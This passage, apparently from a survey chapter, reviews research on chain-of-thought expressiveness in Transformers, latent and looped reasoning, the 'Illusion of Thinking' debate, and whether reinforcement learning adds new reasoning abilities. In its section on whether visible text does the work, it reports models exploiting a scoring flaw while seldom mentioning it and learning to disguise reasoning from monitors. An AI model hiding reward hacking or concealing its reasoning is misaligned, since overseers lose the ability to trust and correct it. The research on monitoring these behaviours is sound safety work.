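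Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written steps. Earlier work by Feng and colleagues had shown that a chain of thought lets Transformers solve a particular modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal's results cover whole classes of problems:

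| Written steps | What a Transformer can compute | Assumption behind the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for the claim that it cannot track five objects |
| About log n | Only problems in L | L ≠ NL, for the claim that it cannot decide whether a route exists through one-way links |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including five-object tracking | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for the claim that this is a gain over no steps |
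| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | TC⁰ ≠ P, for the claim that this is a gain over no steps |

NL is the version of L in which the computer may guess and need only find one guess that works.

The proof of the last two rows builds a Transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token for each machine step. The Transformer has to look up what it last wrote in a given memory cell, and Merrill and Sabharwal designed a way for attention to do this. They slightly changed the usual Transformer design, in particular by letting each layer normalise selected parts of its input separately.

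Li and colleagues instead use circuits, proving that a Transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Their construction puts the circuit's wiring diagram into the position encoding, the numbers that represent each token's position. At each step, attention fetches the values of two earlier gates, the rest of the network computes the next gate, and the model writes down the result. Both the circuit and the Transformer can differ for each input length.

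A very short chain of thought adds little in this theory. If a chain has only about log n tokens, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so a fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and pick the consistent one. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that models with such chains stay within TC⁰, a tighter limit than L, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a similar proof. But with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, there are n¹⁵ possible chains of log₂ n tokens, or about 10⁴⁵ for an input of 1,000 tokens. A real network could not check them all, so a chain of ten tokens may well help in practice.

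The limits on answering at once also describe what happens as problems get longer. They do not rule out a deep network tracking 1,000 swaps in one pass, since merging the swaps in pairs takes only 10 rounds. In their survey of such results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) add that modelling choices can matter a great deal, including numerical precision, the type of attention and how normalisation is treated.

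### Whether the assumptions still hold

The Transformer theorems do not rely on the exponential time hypothesis, which held that checking whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied takes time exponential in the number of variables. This was the most prominent of the long-held assumptions that turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) cites several refutations of the hypothesis and derives another.

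They rely on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, L ≠ NL and similar separations, which no one has proved or refuted. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October, and none of the titles concerns TC⁰ and NC¹. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that one of the results shows that random coin flips add nothing to the power of L. NL allows lucky guesses instead of coin flips, so that result leaves L ≠ NL open.

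In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about formulas built from addition and multiplication. The result is a lower bound, which a proof of TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would also need. However, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow concludes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence that P ≠ NP changed only slightly, falling from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted and rising to 96% after the new proof.

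Lower bounds are hard to prove partly because they have to rule out every possible method. Fortnow observes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among many other things, that no set of neural network weights solves certain search problems efficiently. A proof of TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would have to rule out a smaller class, but that class still includes every fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size.

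If TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, a fixed-depth Transformer could track five objects in one pass, provided its internal lists of numbers could lengthen with the input. One version of the limit holds whether or not the two classes are equal. Li and colleagues prove that if every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware, and the program rounds after each addition, the network stays within AC⁰. This class is like TC⁰ without majority gates, and mathematicians have proved that five-object tracking lies outside it. Such a network also cannot determine whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of 1s.

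The 2026 results do make one of the earlier side conditions more precise. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a Transformer with about n steps cannot parse all context-free languages, which include nested structures such as brackets within brackets, unless some algorithm can parse them in close to n² time. The best method they cite takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices. Zhou reports that the exponent for matrix multiplication is now known to be exactly 9/4, whereas the best upper bound had been about 2.37. That method is therefore faster than anyone knew in 2023, but it still takes longer than n² time.

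### From possible weights to trained models

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, using weights chosen by hand. In training, a model has to learn them from examples or rewards. Li and colleagues helped their models a great deal with this by designing the chain of thought for each task and supplying every intermediate result.

Reinforcement learning on final answers gives much less guidance, because it can reinforce only what the model already samples, and it rewards lucky guesses as well as sound working. If a model sometimes writes out the row after each swap, training can reinforce that habit, but theorems about expressive power don't establish how often a base model will do so.

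The constructions also assume that every step is correct, whereas a trained model makes occasional errors. If it gets each swap right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes 100 swaps correctly 37% of the time and 1,000 swaps correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per swap, it completes 1,000 swaps correctly 37% of the time. Long serial computations therefore require either very reliable steps or the ability to detect and correct errors.

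### Whether the visible text does the work

A trained model may also reach its answer by steps other than the ones it writes down. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the intermediate steps, and the models did no better than when they answered directly. Li and colleagues explain that a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

Meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, can still help with other kinds of problem. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small Transformers to use them on problems that split into many independent checks. The extra positions let the networks do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

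*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' visible reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or an apparently leaked answer key. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

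More reinforcement learning on final answers raised the rate at first, but it then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These figures show that a chain of thought can omit something that decided the answer. They are weaker evidence that the text doesn't help produce the answer, because following a hint takes almost no computation. A model can follow a hint like "the professor says C" in a single pass, without writing it down.

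The evaluation organisation METR therefore used harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When using a clue required substantial calculation, the model almost always wrote that calculation out. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly distinguish text that rationalises an answer the model could have reached anyway from text that carries out a computation the model could not do without writing it out. The models they tested could learn to disguise the second kind, but only with considerable help.

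This fits the theory. A model that answers a question about a very long list of swaps has to keep the intermediate state somewhere, and in an ordinary Transformer only written tokens can carry it back to the first layer. The theory does not require these tokens to be readable, so a model could encode the order of the objects in a way people can't read and compute just as well.

### Reasoning in hidden states

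Other designs extend the serial computation without writing text, partly because a token carries little information. A choice from 32,768 tokens carries at most 15 bits, while a list of 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold more than 12,000 bits.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that feeds the list of numbers from a model's top layer directly back in as the next input. The researchers started with a GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning steps and gradually replaced those steps with these lists, which they call "continuous thoughts". On a logic task that requires searching a network of relations, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary chains of thought. On grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9%. One explanation for the logic result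 is that a list of numbers can represent several possible paths at once, whereas a written step usually describes only one.

A looped model instead runs the same group of layers several times before it produces each token. This adds depth without adding weights, and the number of loops can vary. For the five-object task, each loop could perform one round of merging, so ten loops might handle 1,000 swaps. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. Its results on reasoning tests improved with more loops, up to a level of computation comparable to an ordinary model with 50 billion weights.

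In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights on 7.7 trillion tokens. On many tests, these models matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion weights. In controlled experiments, looping helped a model combine the facts it had stored but did not help it store more.

Hidden reasoning has drawbacks. Continuous thoughts have to be computed one after another during training, while an ordinary Transformer can train on all the tokens of a written solution in parallel. People and monitoring programs also cannot read hidden states as they read text. A looped model still produces tokens, so it can also write out a chain of thought.

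### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) questioned how well written reasoning works on long problems. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, and a simulator checked every move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

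The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its standard model V3. The standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens to spare. Including a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not noticeably raise the size at which they failed.

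*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude, pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three. Apple had counted such cases as failures. The reply also argued that full move lists for the larger Hanoi puzzles would exceed the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, models wrote a correct one. Lawsen later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

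The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but it does not account for all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The output limit also explains only part of the Hanoi result. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks would need more than 80,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. Ten disks would need only about 10,000, yet the models were already failing around that size. Writing a program shows that a model can state the method, but Apple was testing whether it could carry the method out.

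*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when they were given only solvable versions. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve it a few moves at a time. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, because a long solution can be easy if it follows a simple repeating pattern.

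Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, described a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. A program called a small standard model separately for each move, giving it the strategy and the current position of the disks. The program sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was far enough ahead in the vote. Even a small model could make each move once it had the strategy and an accurate record of the state, which suggests that the earlier Hanoi failures came largely from errors building up over a long run of steps. The result does not show that one model can do this in a single long answer, because the surrounding program broke up the task and carried the state from one call to the next.

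## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning against a checker makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about how. On one view, training only makes the model more likely to give answers that its base model could already produce. If so, a model that trains on its own outputs will stop improving once it reaches the limit of what its base model could do. On the other view, training can give a model abilities that its base model lacked. The two sides differ on what counts as an ability the base model already had, how many tries it should get and how long training should run, so some of their results conflict less than they seem to.

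### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single try cannot decide between these views. If a model's accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same problems more reliably. Researchers therefore give the base model and the trained model many tries at each problem and compare their pass@k. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

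Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k of the n samples, picked at random, are all wrong. With four samples and one correct answer, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting c/n = 0.25 into the first formula would give 44%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The counting formula is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

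Training can raise a model's accuracy, or pass@1, while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them on 1% of tries. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while pass@256 falls to about 50%, because no number of tries will solve the second problem. The base model overtakes the trained one at k = 69.

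### Results at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this reversal in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they mainly studied Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They compared each one with a version trained with reinforcement learning but no worked solutions. The tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without examples, and made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with images, using starting models that had already undergone instruction tuning or distillation.

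The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model could not, but failed to solve four that the base model could.

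Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems to see how coverage changes during training. The table shows results on 821 similar problems they kept out of training and on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Training steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
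| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Coverage on the held-out problems had clearly fallen by step 450. The MATH-500 column does not fit the paper's statement that base models score higher at large k on every benchmark. On this test, the trained model was one point ahead of the base model after 150 steps, and the models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms in the paper's comparison also scored slightly higher than the base model.

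They then measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. This check covered only two problems. Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning only makes existing ones easier to sample.

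Two other studies support the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions a model could answer before and after training. More questions had a verified success only before training than only after it.

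### Matching trained models by sampling alone

If training only makes good existing answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same thing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. It aims to draw each complete answer y with probability proportional to

p(y)^α,

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is 4 in most of their experiments. This makes likely answers much more likely and unlikely ones rarer still.

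Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose an answer can start with word A, which leads to a single continuation with probability 0.40, or word B, which leads to three continuations with probability 0.20 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.60² = 0.36, so it usually picks B. Power sampling gives A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so it favours A, which leads to the most likely complete answer.

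No program can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the target. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything from there, and uses the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It does this ten times per block, without a checker or training data.

On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6%, power sampling raised this to 74.8%, and training with GRPO raised it to 78.5%. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, two-thirds of the gain from training. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and the GRPO model, which was trained on mathematics, scored 53.7%. Power sampling also kept its advantage over GRPO when the models had more tries at each problem. It generated about nine times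 as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) offers a theory of how training can improve a model without new information. It defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain about. A model may give its best answers the highest probability and still rarely produce them, because searching through all possible answers would take far too long. Training can do part of this search in advance and store the result in the weights. This improves the model only where its certainty is a good guide to quality.

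A limit appears on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base and compared the results with those of the same model trained with GRPO. They also built a hybrid that compares the two models' most probable next tokens at each step. If the tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. The trained model supplies only about 4% of the tokens.

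| Test, pass@1 | Base model | Power sampling | Hybrid | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 22.9% |

Power sampling recovered little of the gain from training, and on AIME 2025 it did no better than always taking the most probable token. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports the compatible result that a closer approximation to the power distribution beats low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well. So on competition problems, training does something other than favour the outputs that were already most probable under the base model.

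The changes are few but hard to imitate. The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright". Forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful, as well as many wording choices not obviously related to checking.

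These results weaken the sharpening explanation but do not prove that training creates abilities. At k = 256, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained model's own pass@256 understates the value of its choices. The hybrid's answers were also more varied than the trained model's, but Zhang and colleagues do not establish that the variety is why it solved more problems.

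### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the reward does not depend on whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, the model cannot have learned much mathematics from the reward.

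It is not obvious why random rewards have any effect, since a coin toss gives good and bad attempts the same average advantage and the updates should cancel out. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule breaks this balance and reinforces what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and strengthening that habit could help it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. A stronger model may benefit from this because more of its likely answers are right.

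Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that both random rewards and rewards for wrong answers helped the Qwen model but did little for Llama or harmed it. The required prompt format also probably lowered the base model's starting score, so part of the gain may have come from the model getting used to the format.

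The gains from random rewards do not generalise well. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they largely vanished on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the model could not have memorised. The random-reward experiment is good evidence that scores on an old benchmark can rise without new ability, but it is much weaker evidence about runs that also improve results on new, hard problems.

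*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to look for dormant abilities. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens with random rewards, once with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and once without. The resulting accuracies differed sharply. The researchers' explanation is that the instruction alone can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

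### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which become more likely as k grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@256 of 23%, and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Guessing common answers works better. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that always answering "2" is right for 2.69% of a set of 7,500 MATH problems, and that the ten most common answers cover 20.6% of them.

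To check whether the base model was just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. On grade-school mathematics, the model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge. So guessing does not explain all of the base model's successes, but six problems are too few to say how much of its lead at large k depends on luck.

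Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts a try as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. The estimator is the same, except that c counts only these tries. A smaller DeepSeek reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers reviewed some doubtful cases by hand.

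They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little at large k on MATH-500, where the base model could already solve most problems properly. On Minerva, training brought no improvement.

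This answers the claim that the two models cover the same AIME problems, if the judge is reliable. Wen and colleagues name the judge's reliability as a key limitation. The judge is itself a reasoning model, so it may fault a base model's untidy working more readily than text that resembles its own.

They also show why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose a sound chain of thought leads to the right answer with probability a, a flawed one does so with a lower probability b, and a share q of the model's chains are sound. Under GRPO, the average advantage is

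- (1 − q)(a − b)/s for a sound chain
- −q(a − b)/s for a flawed one,

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is 0.9, b is 0.1 and q is 0.1, these come to about +1.87 and −0.21, so training favours sound reasoning even though the checker never reads it. But the theorem does not explain how sound reasoning could arise if q is zero.

Programming avoids most of the guessing problem, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained by reinforcement learning starting from a distilled version of R1. With up to 1,024 tries, it stayed ahead of its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Skywork-OR1, trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead on the one version they report for it. Yue and colleagues, who tested different trained models, had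 seen the starting models catch up on such problems. Lucky guesses cannot explain the programming results, which suggest that the outcome depends on how a model is trained.

### Combining known skills

A model might also gain an ability by learning to combine skills it already has. Researchers can test this with artificial tasks, where they control what the model has seen. Yuan and colleagues did this in 2025 with functions that transform strings of letters, and reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain functions it already knows separately. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a later experiment with 24 of the same functions. The prompt doesn't include their definitions, so the model has to recall what each function does as well as apply them in order.

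*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this, using chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. The researchers first trained a model to imitate worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems. The model learned to handle these chains if the worked solutions had included chains of two. When they covered only single problems, reinforcement learning didn't help, even though the model had every skill it needed. The researchers say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

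*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately, and then tested them on problems that need both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but in almost all cases failed to combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success with programs that simulate moving objects. Models that had almost never solved these tasks before training learned to solve them, and could then combine skills without further practice. The paper suggests that programs are easier to combine because one piece of code can be joined to another, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect its parts.

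Both studies also included problems that require a different kind of solution, and accuracy on these stayed near zero after training. So reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities to longer or combined versions of what it knows, especially if the model has seen a few simple combinations, but these experiments provide little evidence that it produces new methods.

### Agents that use tools

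*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to models that can search for information. Its measure, PASS@(k, T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of searching. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k. T matters because some questions need several searches, each depending on the one before. For example, a model asked for the nationality of a film's director may have to look up the director before it can look up the nationality, so repeating the first search many times will not help.

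The experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained two versions of it on the same 200 questions. One version learned by imitating expert solutions, and the other learned by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Each model then made 64 attempts at each test question, with 100 questions of each type and up to five rounds of searching on the two search tasks.

| Questions solved at least once | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning |
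|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

Zhai and colleagues tested an agent on questions where the second search depends on the first. On a single try, the starting model did slightly better than the model trained with reinforcement learning, at 36.3% against 33.5%. As the number of tries (k) grew, the trained model moved ahead and its lead widened, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

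The numbers are too small to establish this. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The two search tasks combined have ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. On the mathematics questions, which were not used in training, three problems were gained and three lost, so changes of that size can occur without any real change in ability. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation missed and missed one that imitation solved.

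Their explanation also partly supports the first view. They found that training shifted probability towards search strategies that the starting model already used, and added few new ones. The main change was in how the model reasoned about the search results.

### What a base model "could already" do

Taken literally, the claim that training only reweights existing answers excludes almost nothing. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best possible result is then

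π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y)/β).

An answer with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability. But a language model gives every token some probability, so every answer is possible unless the sampling program rules out unlikely tokens. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so any correct answer could become common if it were ever sampled during training.

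The practical question is therefore which correct answers training can find. If a model solves a problem once in a million tries, its pass@256 is about 0.03%, and few people would say it can solve the problem. Training that made the model reliable would give it a useful new ability, even though it could already produce every step. This change can happen gradually, with learning on easier problems raising the success rate on harder ones until training begins to sample correct answers to them.

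A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level, so zero successes do not show that the model cannot solve it. Raising k, the number of attempts per problem, detects rarer abilities but also counts more lucky guesses as successes, unless a judge or a strict checker examines the work.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through ordinary reinforcement learning. Some problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number as training went on, so the gains were not visible in the total. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256, while training on easier ones could lower it. This partly reconciles the two views, because coverage can shrink overall even while a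 model learns to solve new problems.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make the model learn from problems that ordinary training cannot use because every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, the model attempts every training problem 256 times to measure how hard it is. A stronger teacher model then writes solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model rarely solves and ten that are slightly too hard for it. The model first trains to imitate these solutions, then trains on a wider set of problems with GRPO.

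Across five models, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed on 538 test problems in total, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but could no longer solve 38 others that they had been able to solve before.

Two things limit what this result shows. First, the teacher's solutions are external data, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds new ways of reasoning, but it does show that a few examples can be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Second, the starting scores are suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2025 problems on a single try and 12.2% of them in 256 tries, while Zhang and colleagues measured about 21% on a single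 try for the base version of that model. Another starting model scored 0% on a single try at AIME 2024, although Wen and colleagues used the same model as their judge. A low limit on answer length or a problem with answer formats could produce such scores. If so, some of the 226 problems were never beyond the models' abilities.

Researchers on each side have answered some of the other's evidence. Memorised test problems can account for much of the random-reward result, and power sampling fails to match training on AIME. On the other side, teacher guidance could explain the curriculum result, and the gains from tool use may reflect a reweighting of old strategies. Researchers who think reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities have no good explanation yet for the programming results of Wen and colleagues, or for skills that rise from near zero. The loss of coverage, which several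 groups have measured, has not been explained away by those who think it adds abilities.

### How long training runs and what it covers

Yue and colleagues followed their run for 450 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that short runs on a single subject end before a model has explored much. According to Wen and colleagues, the study found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training but also acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. It is therefore evidence that longer training can add reasoning patterns, but not that it avoids this loss. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* similarly finds that short training mostly teaches formatting, while sustained training modestly improves reasoning.

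Nathan Lambert, whose lecture supplied the prime sum example, raised a related objection. He considered the training sets in the study by Yue and colleagues too narrow to show the fundamental limits of reinforcement learning, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Yang Yue, the lead researcher, noted that the study focused on models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and that OpenAI's models probably also go through imitation and distillation. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but these results do not show whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or search.

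*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) explains much of the disagreement by controlling what a model sees at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the limit of the model's ability. Standard mathematics and programming tests often fail the first condition, because pretraining text contains so many similar problems. Artificial tasks can meet both conditions, which may be why models more often show new abilities on them.

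The second condition becomes harder to meet as training continues. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B, after about 400 steps the model solved most of the training problems on almost every attempt. For a typical one of these problems, the judge found errors in about 30% of the chains of thought that reached the right answer. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is flawed, so further steps on the same problems could not correct those errors. A longer run therefore needs either a stricter reward or a steady supply of harder problems.

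## The case that a closed loop runs out of things to learn

A model could write its own harder problems, along with the answers. Some researchers argue that this cannot work for long, because whatever the model writes comes from what it has already learned. They rely on a theorem from information theory and on experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own text got worse.

### The data processing inequality

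The argument follows a chain. The world (W) produces data (D), developers train a model (M₀) on the data, that model writes synthetic data (S), and a new model (M₁) trains on the synthetic data:

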